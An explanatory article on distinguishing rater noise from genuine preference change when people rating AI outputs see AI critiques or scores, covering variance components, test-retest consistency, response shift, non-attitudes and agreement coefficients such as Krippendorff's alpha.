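# Telling Rater Noise from Preference Change in AI-Assisted Evaluation

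## What a human rating contains

A human rating is a judgment that a person, the rater, records about an AI system's output, such as an answer or a summary. It may be a score, a label such as "accurate", or a choice between two outputs. Raters increasingly see an AI's opinion while judging. For example, a rater might give an answer 4 out of 7 for helpfulness on Monday, then read an AI critique of the same answer on Friday and give it a 6.

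Several things could explain the two extra points. The rater may have learned from the critique that a step that looked wrong was right, or may have deferred to it without being persuaded. Perhaps the rater was tired on Monday, or spent the week reading worse answers and now finds this one good by comparison. Some raters waver between 4 and 6 on such answers with or without help. The rater may also have come to care about different things in an answer. Only this last explanation involves a changed preference, and a reader can't tell from the two scores whether it is the right one.

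### Why people rate AI outputs, and how AI helps them

Much of the demand for ratings comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a program that predicts those choices by giving each output a number called a reward, and adjust the AI system to produce outputs with high rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual assumption that the probability of a rater preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a one-unit advantage gives about 73%. Because the reward model is fitted to raters' choices, anything that systematically changes those choices also changes the model and, through it, the system in training. This includes deference, because the data don't distinguish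 choices made out of deference from those made out of conviction.

Developers also use ratings to measure finished systems. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that where users need to agree with a model's decisions, as in detecting toxic language, developers should train and test the model on those users' judgments. Inconsistent labels can distort such tests. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found enough inconsistency in two benchmarks to change the performance estimates for people and for ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

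AI help is most tempting in oversight, where people check work that is hard to check unaided. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters to verify 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Their AI assistant could show search results, quoted evidence, reasoning about each claim, a verdict, or a confidence score. One version gave one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Written critiques are another common form of help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invent problems.

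A suggestion is any judgment the AI shows the rater, including a critique or score. Raters who can see a suggestion are in the assisted condition, and those who can't are in the unassisted condition. Search results and quotations are borderline cases because the AI chooses what to quote but gives no verdict.

### The parts of a rating

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = output's general standing − rater's severity + rater's reaction to this output + occasion + condition + residual

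The output's general standing is the average rating it would get if everyone who might have rated it did so without AI assistance. This average may differ from the rating the output deserves, because a fluent but false output can still be rated highly.

Severity is a rater's general tendency to give lower ratings than others to outputs of equal quality. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teams working with and without AI, four raters scored the same 148 submissions. The strictest rater's scores averaged 3.05 and the most lenient rater's 5.36. Because all four scored everything, this gap cancels out of any comparison between teams. If the strict rater had scored mostly the work done without AI and the lenient one mostly the work done with it, the gap would have looked like a benefit of AI. Severity can also differ by criterion, the dimension being rated. *Reliability of AI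 Agents* (2026) compares reviewers who scored recordings of an AI agent. One of them scored 1.40 standard deviations lower on latency (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure. Reviewers differed in strictness when they had to judge a degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but very little when they recorded an event, such as whether the video froze.

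The rater's particular reaction is the part of a stable difference between raters that severity doesn't explain. For example, one reviewer is hard on quantitative proposals and easy on qualitative ones, while a colleague is the reverse. Taste explains only part of this. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) lists six things that make reviewers of scientific papers apply the same criteria differently: familiarity with the topic, expertise, views about what research is worth pursuing, intellectual and stylistic preferences, effort, and the means to check claims. At most two of these concern what the reviewer values.

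The occasion is the session in which the rater judges, including the rater's fatigue, time pressure and recent comparisons. The occasion affects careful professionals too. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* reports an experiment in which 65 examiners judged some of the same sets of handwriting twice. They repeated their exact conclusion 68% of the time and came within one category of it 92% of the time. The two conclusions directly contradicted each other in only 1% of the pairs.

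The condition is how much higher or lower a rating is because the rater can see an AI's suggestion. This is the effect that studies of assistance are meant to measure. Treating it as a single number is a simplification, because suggestions may raise the ratings of some outputs and lower those of others. The average effect can then be near zero even though many ratings changed.

The residual includes everything else, such as mistakes in entering the score and rounding a feeling of "about four and a half" to a 4 or a 5.

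Many writers use terms from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein to describe noise. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) divides it into level noise (differences in severity), pattern noise (particular reactions) and occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to cancer radiotherapy, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. The discrepancy is understandable, because if each rater sees each output only once, nobody can tell a lasting dislike (pattern noise) from the effect of a bad afternoon (occasion noise).

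With invented values, the Monday and Friday ratings might break down in either of these ways:

| Part | Monday, score 4 | Friday, if the critique mattered | Friday, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standing | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Severity | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Reaction to this output | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Occasion | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Condition | 0 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Residual | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
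| Total | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Each Friday column adds up to 6, and observers see only that total. Even in the column where the critique mattered, it accounts for less than half of the rise.

In studies of assistance, rater noise is variation in ratings of the same output that the experimental condition does not explain. Kraus and Kroll reserve "noise" for unwanted variation and call disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience "signal". That distinction makes sense for someone who wants a model to respect those beliefs, but for someone asking whether a critique changed the ratings, a stable difference in taste between two raters is also noise to control for.

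### Three comparisons

People who write about rating quality often run together three comparisons that the sum keeps apart.

When different raters judge the same output at the same time and under the same condition, the output's general standing cancels out of the comparison. The remaining differences come mostly from the raters' severity and their reactions to the output, not from a change in anyone's preferences. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, observes that this comparison underlies both main approaches to disagreement, merging raters into a single "ground truth" and treating their differences as information.

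Comparing a rater's scores with the same rater's later scores removes the effects of severity and particular reactions, so far as they are stable, and leaves those of the occasion and the residual. The results can be quite different from those of a comparison between raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of AI responses were. Agreement between raters was modest, from 0.33 for similarity of meaning to 0.61 for similarity of form, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the same raters were highly consistent when they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, so the differences between them were fairly stable.

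In *Consistency is Key* (2023), sixteen crowdworkers labelled short texts on four language tasks, then did so again two weeks later. Any two of them agreed on 66.7% of labels on average, while a typical rater agreed with their own earlier labels on 74.2%. Agreement between different raters was thus only 7.5 percentage points lower than a rater's agreement with themselves after two weeks. The study deliberately used texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary texts. A search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

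Change over time can also have a direction. Shvets had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, in runs months apart. The reader cut the texts in much the same places each time but labeled the segments differently, because the labels followed a similar sequence of functions that started one step apart. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unassisted raters judged 75.1% of sentences correctly in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one, whose raters came from the same pool after it had gained practice. If an AI assistant had been introduced between those waves, researchers might have mistakenly credited it with the improvement.

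The last comparison is between a rater's unassisted judgment and the same rater's assisted judgment. The difference between them reflects the condition, but also the occasion and the residual, because nobody can judge the same output twice at the same moment. An article in The Conversation on Kahneman's work gives a close parallel. A fingerprint analyst who sees only the print and calls it a match one day and inconclusive another shows noise, while an analyst who changes the verdict after hearing that ballistics evidence points elsewhere shows bias. The rater on Friday resembles the second analyst, except that the critique is about the answer itself, so being moved by it may be reasonable. The rater might also have moved to a 6 without the critique, through the same kind of noise that affected the first analyst.

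Only these last two comparisons concern change. Raters can disagree widely without any of them changing their judgments, and if they all shift equally, their disagreement stays the same. A randomized experiment can partly substitute for following the same people, though it doesn't show any one person's judgment changing. When raters are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI's help, the unassisted group's ratings indicate how the assisted group would have rated without it, and the difference between the group averages estimates the average effect of that help. *Too Late to Prune* points out that rating noise unrelated to the randomly assigned condition makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

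A systematic change in the expected rating (the average over many imagined repetitions) is a judgment shift, whatever its cause. It is also a preference shift only if the rater's values changed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that many ratings express a preference at all.

### Variance, reliability, chance and bias

Variance measures how spread out a set of ratings is. If four ratings of one output are 3, 4, 6 and 7, their average is 5 and their squared distances from it are 4, 1, 1 and 4. The variance is the average of those squares, 2.5, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 1.6. When the parts of a rating are independent of one another, their variances add up to the total variance. An analyst can then estimate how much of the total comes from outputs, raters or occasions, given data in which these vary separately.

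Because of this variance, a single pair of ratings proves little. Suppose the occasion and the residual together give a rater's scores a standard deviation of one point. If the noise follows a bell curve, two unassisted ratings of the same output will differ by two points or more in roughly one pair in six.

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the things rated. Hesselberg and colleagues illustrate it with a thermometer, which is usable if its successive readings differ by 0.3 °C but not if they differ by 3 °C, even when there is a good reason for the difference. In their data from four Norwegian research funders, the reliability of a single reviewer's score ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, so at least 70% of the variance came from something other than the application. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised reliability to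 between 0.50 and 0.65.

Raters also agree by chance. If two people each call 80% of outputs "acceptable" without reading any of them, they will match on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). A raw agreement rate such as the 66.7% above therefore means little unless the reader knows how often each label occurs. Agreement coefficients account for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance.

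Systematic bias is error that leans the same way each time. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) stress in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that high agreement does not protect against it, because raters who misread an instruction in the same way will agree with one another and be wrong. Kahneman and his co-authors divide the average squared error into the bias squared plus the noise squared, and averaging over raters shrinks only the noise. If each rater's noise has a standard deviation of 1.2 points and all of them lean half a point too high, a single rating has an average squared error of 1.69. Averaging nine raters reduces it to 0.41, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.26. Adding more raters cannot reduce it below 0.25, which is the square of their shared half-point bias.

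Raters share many errors even without AI help. In the first wave of the Gemini experiment, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote, from about five and a half ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority of five such raters would have been right about 90% of the time, and even a majority of three about 84%. The rule for breaking ties may account for some of the shortfall, but the main cause is probably that many raters misjudged the same sentences. Showing every rater the same AI suggestion adds another source of shared error. If the suggestion is wrong and raters follow it, averaging does not remove the mistake, and the raters' closer agreement makes the average look more trustworthy than it is.

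## When a changed judgment is a changed preference

Suppose a study has dealt with the noise. One group of raters scores the same sixty answers twice without help, a week apart, and the group's average barely moves. A second, randomly assigned group scores them first without help and then with an AI critique in view, and its average rises by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Chance is now a poor explanation for the rise, and it is tempting to reason as follows:

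1. The same raters judged the same outputs differently with assistance.
2. The difference exceeds the unassisted baseline, which is how much the same raters' judgments vary when they judge the same outputs twice without help.
3. So the raters' preferences changed.

The first two lines establish only a judgment shift. To reach the third, the argument needs at least five more premises:

- The raters knew the same facts about the outputs both times.
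- They read the criterion, such as "helpful", the same way both times.
- They used the scale the same way both times.
- They reported their own judgment and did not defer to the AI's.
- Their new judgment persists once the AI is gone.

Any of these can fail even when the first two lines are true. Survey researchers faced the underlying problem long before anyone rated AI outputs. In *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, Smith and Stephenson note that researchers repeat a question to the same person for two distinct purposes, to calculate measurement error and to measure true change. A single pair of answers can't do both. An unassisted baseline indicates how much change to expect from error alone, but not what kind of change occurred.

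### New facts and deference

A rater gives 3 out of 7 to an answer that warns against combining two common medicines, because the rater believes the combination is safe. The AI critique quotes the leaflet that comes with one of the medicines, which gives the same warning, and the rater raises the score to 6. The rater wanted accurate medical answers both before and after reading the critique, and only changed their belief about whether this answer was accurate. If the critique had misquoted the leaflet, the rater would have ended up with a false belief but the same values.

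Now suppose the AI shows only a score of 6. The rater still thinks the answer deserves a 3, but assumes the AI is more reliable about medicines and enters a 6. This is deference, which may be sensible when the criterion is accuracy. It makes less sense when the question is how much the rater likes an answer, because the AI has no obvious advantage in judging that.

Persistence separates these two cases only roughly. A deferring rater will tend to drift back towards 3 when the AI is gone, unless they remember its score, while the rater who read the leaflet will probably stay at 6. A lasting shift is therefore evidence against deference, but learning a fact would probably produce one too, so the argument needs the premise about facts as well as the one about persistence.

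### A moved scale or a redefined criterion

Researchers who evaluated workplace training in the 1970s had a similar difficulty. They gave people questionnaires before and after a programme, but the programme could change how people answered as well as what they were describing. In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and colleagues distinguished three kinds of change. Alpha change is a difference measured on the same scale, with the same understanding of what is being measured. In beta change, respondents have recalibrated the scale. In gamma change, they have reconceived what is being measured. Later researchers, especially in health, use the term "response shift" for recalibration and reconception.

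Suppose a rater who has used the whole scale from 1 to 7 sees an AI give twenty answers scores between 5 and 7. The rater recalibrates and starts treating 5 as a poor mark. Middling answers that got a 4 on Monday get a 6 on Friday, but the rater would still put the answers in much the same order.

Reconception can change the order in which a rater ranks answers. For example, a rater might at first take "helpful" to mean "tells me what to do", but the AI's critiques repeatedly praise answers for admitting uncertainty. The rater comes to read "helpful" as including candour, and so scores cautious answers higher and confident ones lower. The average score may not change.

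*The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* argues that researchers may infer alpha, or real, change only after they have ruled out gamma and beta change. Ruling them out is difficult. Terborg (1982), in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, compared two techniques for doing so with individual respondents and concluded that one could create serious problems of interpretation. Rating AI outputs adds another difficulty, because a manager may really behave differently after training, whereas the text of an answer stays the same between ratings. If the scale and the criterion have also stayed the same, a different rating must mean that the rater's assessment has changed, and that could still be due to new facts, deference or values.

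Standardizing scores can remove real differences in how much raters like the answers, along with differences in how they use the scale. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people from around the world talk to 21 language models and score the responses on a slider, recorded as 1 to 100. Some participants might score consistently lower than others because they use the slider differently or because the models serve them worse. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations with their data, and standardizing each participant's scores would remove the difference in either case. Similarly, if an analyst standardizes one person's assisted and unassisted scores separately, a rater who has come to like all the answers more will look the same as one who only uses the scale differently.

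It can also be hard to tell a redefined criterion from a changed preference. If the instructions define "helpful" and the rater misread them, correcting the mistake is not a change in values. But if the instructions let the rater decide what matters, deciding that candour counts for more is hard to distinguish from caring more about it. Scoring each quality separately can help. If a rater gives an answer the same scores for accuracy, candour and clarity as before but a higher overall score, the rater has changed how much each quality counts. Provided the overall scale has stayed the same and deference has been ruled out, this is about as close as ratings alone come to showing a preference change.

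### Outputs with more than one right answer

Some outputs support two answers. For example, a rater deciding whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" defensible, depending on what the instructions mean by "toxic". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They distinguish a rater's response set, which contains every answer the rater finds reasonable, from a forced choice, the single answer that most rating tasks require.

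A suggestion can change raters' forced choices without changing their response sets. Suppose that 20% of raters find only "yes" reasonable, 50% find only "no" reasonable, and 30% accept either. If the raters who accept either split evenly, the forced choices are 35% "yes" and 65% "no". If an AI then suggests "yes" and all the raters who accept either follow it, the split becomes 50% to 50%. Fifteen in every hundred raters have switched answers because the suggestion broke a tie, but each still finds the same answers reasonable as before.

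Nobody could tell this from the recorded choices, because a 35% to 65% split would also arise if every rater accepted exactly one answer. The move to 50% would then mean that 15% of raters had come to reject an answer they used to accept. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, researchers can recover the response sets from the forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it tells raters what to do when several answers seem right. Adding a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, would fully specify the toxicity task. Researchers can also ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable.

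Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing an AI judge to stand in for human raters, across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. Judges selected for matching people's forced choices performed as much as 30% worse than judges selected using response sets, largely because people and models broke ties differently. The study tested AI judges, not people assisted by AI, but the same effect can arise whenever raters break ties differently under two conditions, and an AI suggestion could easily cause them to do so.

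### Answers with no settled preference behind them

A rater may also have no preference for the rating to reflect. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to rating AI outputs, use the term "non-attitudes" for answers that people give to be cooperative, or to avoid seeming ignorant, when they hold no real opinion.

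In Converse's data, people's first and second answers predicted their third answers equally well. If opinions had been drifting, the second answers should have predicted the third better. On the question that best fitted this pattern, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, the public appeared to consist of people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random. Two interviews could not have shown this, because random answers and real changes of opinion can both produce a switch of sides.

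Suppose a rater has to score "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello", but has no view about it and might enter any score. If an AI shows a score of 80, the rater has no reason to prefer another score and may well enter 80. Repeated over many such outputs, this would produce a large, systematic shift, well beyond the unassisted baseline, even though the rater had no preference to change.

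Constructed preferences are a less extreme case. Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on a 1995 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, hold that people often have no existing verdict and form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. This would explain why people may choose one option over another but give the rejected one the higher score, and why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different decisions. The political scientist John Zaller offered a related account, in which a person holds a range of considerations and answers from the ones that happen to come to mind.

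When an AI gives a noncommittal answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model, a rater may see the answer as balanced or as evasive. If a critique calls it evasive, the rater will probably think of evasiveness and mark it down. The rater learned nothing new and may not have deferred to the critique, and would have agreed on either day that balance is good and evasiveness is bad.

### How unstable are ratings of AI outputs?

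Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of instability in two existing datasets. In the PRISM data, they found 683 pairs in which one person had scored two nearly identical combinations of prompt and response. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores were at least 15 points apart. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Here Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts, and 240 of 673 pairs, or 36%, differed by at least 15 points.

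The median PRISM rater also gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure is more alarming but needs more caution, because it appears to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs that matched on the prompt alone. PRISM participants saw up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, so many of those pairs probably compare different answers to the same question, whose scores should differ.

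The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and sorted these by what they thought had caused the difference.

| Classification | Cases | Average gap, in points | An example, with the scores one person gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | The noncommittal reply about Kanye West: 87 and 54 |
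| Measurement artifact, such as inattention | 4 | 31.0 | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

The table includes only cases where the scores differed by 15 points or more, so the 57% is the share of non-attitudes among those 44 cases, not among all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings. Kirk and colleagues compared the scores the same participant gave to identical prompts and responses, and found a median difference of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. One participant gave the same greeting 97, 93 and 97, which is evidence against the idea that ratings of greetings are arbitrary.

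That comparison may be too flattering, though, because different models sometimes gave word-for-word identical answers, and a participant who saw them side by side could easily give them matching scores. Side-by-side display may also affect the 44 cases. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two responses from the same model at a time. Some of the identical pairs may therefore have appeared on one screen, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as scored on separate occasions. A gap of 50 points between two identical texts on one screen looks more like a slip than a change of mind. Four of the nine cases they describe in detail include a score of exactly 50, which might mean that some people left the slider near its midpoint.

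The sorting also relied heavily on what the outputs were about. When the researchers couldn't think of a stable preference that someone could plausibly have about the content, they leaned towards calling the ratings non-attitudes. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, this way, and none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. Ghafouri and colleagues take this strong association as support for their categories, but much of it follows from how they assigned them. One person gave a reply to a thank-you message 100 and 50, which the researchers called a non-attitude. They called the same pair of scores a constructed preference when it was for cookbook advice given to someone who had asked for a story, so only the content distinguishes the two diagnoses. The researchers say that the classifications are interpretations and that the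 two conditions may produce identical behaviour.

An analysis of PluriHarms tests the effect of wording. The analysts judged three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words, yet in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

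The difficulty is that the prompts may not have been equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 original prompts, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. Two very similar prompts in the final set could therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in harmfulness. The reactor prompts are consistent with this, since raters gave one an average score of 79.6 and the other 64.7. A difference caused only by individual instability should mostly have averaged out. The gap could reflect either a shared reaction to wording or a shared and reasonable view that one request is worse.

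Each person rated each prompt only once, so there is also no baseline for how often the same people's ratings would have moved by more than 30 points if they had seen the same wording twice. A supplementary survey by Ghafouri and colleagues showed people reworded pairs directly, but it had only 15 participants, about two of whom changed their ratings by 15 points or more.

Their most consequential claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But in simulations that drew five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or about 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts, or about 7%. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two.

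This calculation also uses "inconsistent" in an unusual sense. For each rater, the researchers took the variance of scores for different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided it by the variance expected for a random selection of that rater's scores. A rater who judges mainly by theme gets a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes sharply between mild and serious privacy questions gets a high ratio and counts as inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores again tomorrow. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, but this may have more to do with how finely people discriminate within a theme than with whether their preferences are stable.

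### Could a richer noise model handle this?

A statistician might object that none of this calls for a new theory, because existing models can give each rater a severity and an error rate and each output a difficulty. Researchers can then add parameters until the model fits whatever inconsistency they find.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such extensions are available but argue that the categories are still needed, mainly because different kinds of response need different remedies. A non-attitude contains no information about values, so they would exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference contains some information as long as the wording stays fixed, so the remedy is to ask more carefully. A confused rater needs better instructions. Treating all of these as different amounts of noise obscures which remedy each one needs. They add that the inconsistency they found leans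 towards more permissive judgments of harm, which a standard noise model handles poorly.

The second reason is fairly weak, even setting aside the doubts about their measure, because a model can let raters differ in both leniency and variability and let the two be correlated. The first is stronger, but it doesn't show that statistics can't help. Converse's division of the public into people with fixed opinions and people answering at random is itself a statistical model, and three rounds of interviews made it possible to test. A model needs data for which the competing explanations make different predictions. With one rating per person per output, extra parameters can't distinguish a non-attitude from a strongly held minority view. They may be able to with repeated ratings, varied wording, and ratings made both with and without assistance. Later sections cover designs that provide such data.

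### Why consistency isn't enough

Ghafouri and colleagues propose that a genuine preference should show up consistently when researchers ask equivalent questions. They treat consistency as necessary for a valid measurement but not sufficient. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very stable ratings, but they will mislead researchers who meant "emotionally supportive" or "easy to act on".

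Raters can also give stable answers without having a preference. If they choose between two answers by tossing a coin on each of three occasions, about a quarter of them will give the same answer every time. Raters may also remember their last answer and repeat it. A rater who can see an AI's verdicts and always copies them will be perfectly consistent if those verdicts don't change.

If a preference had to be stable to count as real, someone whose preference changed would be wrongly judged to have had none. A person who valued brevity in March but thoroughness by June will rate the same answer differently in those months. A genuine shift appears as stable ratings before the change and stable ratings at a different level after it. Converse allowed that a small number of people might have moved from one real opinion to another, but could not test for them conclusively.

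Ghafouri and colleagues list other marks of a genuine preference, including that it predicts what people actually choose and fits with their related attitudes. If the critiques really made a rater value candour more, the rater should therefore also favour candid answers that the AI never commented on, and should pick a candid assistant for their own use. Asking people what they value is quicker but less reliable. In PRISM, what participants had said mattered to them in an AI model correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing one, though Kirk and colleagues caution that the task's design may be partly responsible.

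### Do constructed preferences count?

People who accept that raters often build their preferences on the spot can still disagree about how useful the resulting ratings are. On one view, the ratings are a weak but usable signal. Zaller's account supports this view, because the considerations a person draws on are their own even if a particular answer reflects only some of them. If a rater gives the reply about Kanye West 87 when thinking of its balance and 54 when thinking of its evasiveness, an average of around 70 over many askings is evidence of how that rater weighs the two. Ghafouri and colleagues lean toward this view. They call constructed preferences a weak signal and recommend interpreting them with caution.

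On the other view, such ratings are artifacts of the procedure. An average over many wordings depends on which ones the researchers included, and no set of wordings has a special claim to be neutral. When people choose one option but score the other higher, averaging the two results doesn't reveal an existing preference. Ghafouri and colleagues come close to this position too, writing that in many domains "the preference does not exist before the question".

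The disagreement affects what it could mean for an AI to change a rater's preference. If people have a lasting stock of considerations, a critique may only make some of them more salient, and the rater's judgments should return to their old average once the AI is gone and the questions vary again. A preference shift would be a lasting change in the stock itself or in how the rater weighs it. If there is no such stock, the unassisted rating is no more the rater's own than the assisted one, and an experiment can show only that two procedures produce different answers. The artifact view seems too strong as a general claim, since Converse found that some people do hold stable opinions. Whether raters have stable preferences about a particular set of outputs can be tested by checking whether their averages over varied wordings and occasions stabilize without an AI present. If they do, the raters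 have a preference that an AI could change.

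## Krippendorff's alpha and agreement within a group

Checking whether a rater's averages stabilize takes repeated ratings, which few studies collect. Studies more often report how well different raters agreed, and when some raters had AI help, it is natural to compare agreement with and without it. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, in which several people sort the same texts into categories and researchers need to know whether the results depend on who sorted them. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed it as the standard measure because it works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale and incomplete data.

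The definition is short:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same output. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when ratings of the same output differ more than ratings drawn at random.

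Suppose two unassisted raters label each of ten AI answers "yes" if it is acceptable and "no" if it isn't. Both say yes to three answers, both say no to three, and they split on four. Observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.40. The raters gave 20 labels in total, ten of each kind, so two labels drawn at random will differ with probability 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19), or 0.526. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.526, which is 0.24. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a shortcut for two raters and two possible labels. In this example it is 1 − (19 × 4)/(10 × 10), where 19 is one less than the number of labels given, 4 is the number of splits, and the two tens are the numbers of yeses and noes.

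### Distances and missing ratings

Two yes-or-no labels either match or they don't. On a seven-point scale, a 6 is closer to a 7 than a 1 is, and alpha can account for this with a distance function.

- For nominal data, meaning categories with no order, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't.
- For interval data, where each step on the scale is the same size, it is the squared difference between the scores. A 3 and a 5 are 4 apart.
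- For ordinal data, which have an order but no fixed step size, it depends on how many ratings lie between the two ranks, counting half of those at each end. This number is then squared. If raters used 1 nine times and 2 thirteen times, the distance is 11 squared.

Krippendorff's main example has four raters and twelve units, with seven of the 48 possible ratings missing. A unit with *m* ratings yields *m* × (*m* − 1) ordered pairs, each weighted by 1/(*m* − 1) so that every rating counts once. One unit has a single rating, which is dropped because it can't be paired. The remaining 40 ratings give an alpha of 0.743 with nominal distances, 0.815 with ordinal and 0.849 with interval. The last two are higher because most disagreements are between neighbouring values.

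The choice of distance can change alpha greatly. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which four pathologists assessed 50 breast cancer biopsies. On a ten-level measure of how fast the cells were multiplying, observed agreement was only 10%. Alpha was 0.20 when the researchers treated the levels as unordered names and 0.81 when they treated them as ordered. The pathologists rarely chose the same level but usually chose nearby ones.

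With interval distances, alpha has a familiar interpretation. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, shows that it estimates the share of rating variance that comes from the things rated, in a model that puts everything else into a single error term. Severity, particular reactions, occasions and slips all go into that term together. For example, two pairs of raters might score five answers like this:

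| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first rater | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Pair 1, second rater | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Pair 2, first rater | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Pair 2, second rater | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The first pair rank the answers identically, but one rater is always a point stricter. In the second pair, which rater is stricter varies from answer to answer. Interval alpha is 0.80 for both pairs, so it can't distinguish a consistent difference in strictness from other kinds of disagreement.

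### How alpha differs from the kappas

Cohen's kappa, the best-known alternative, is for two raters who label the same outputs. It calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of using each label, whereas alpha pools everyone's labels. In the example with ten answers, if each rater says yes in two of the four splits, both say yes half the time. They would match by chance on 50% of answers, so kappa is 0.20. If the same rater says yes in all four splits, that rater's rate is 70% and the other's is 30%. They would then match by chance on only 42% of answers, so kappa rises to 0.31, while alpha is 0.24 in both cases.

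Kappa is higher when one rater is consistently more lenient, which may seem perverse. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, defend this with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. The analysts will agree less often than two like-minded ones, but when they do agree, there is more reason to trust them. To judge whether other raters would reproduce the labels, however, Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients such as alpha.

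Fleiss's kappa extends to more than two raters, but despite its name it generalizes Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the labels. Alpha for nominal data is nearly the same as these two but corrects for small samples, which is why it is 0.24 in the example while Scott's pi is 0.20. The example also shows that two-rater alpha is not mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide for language researchers, describes it that way.

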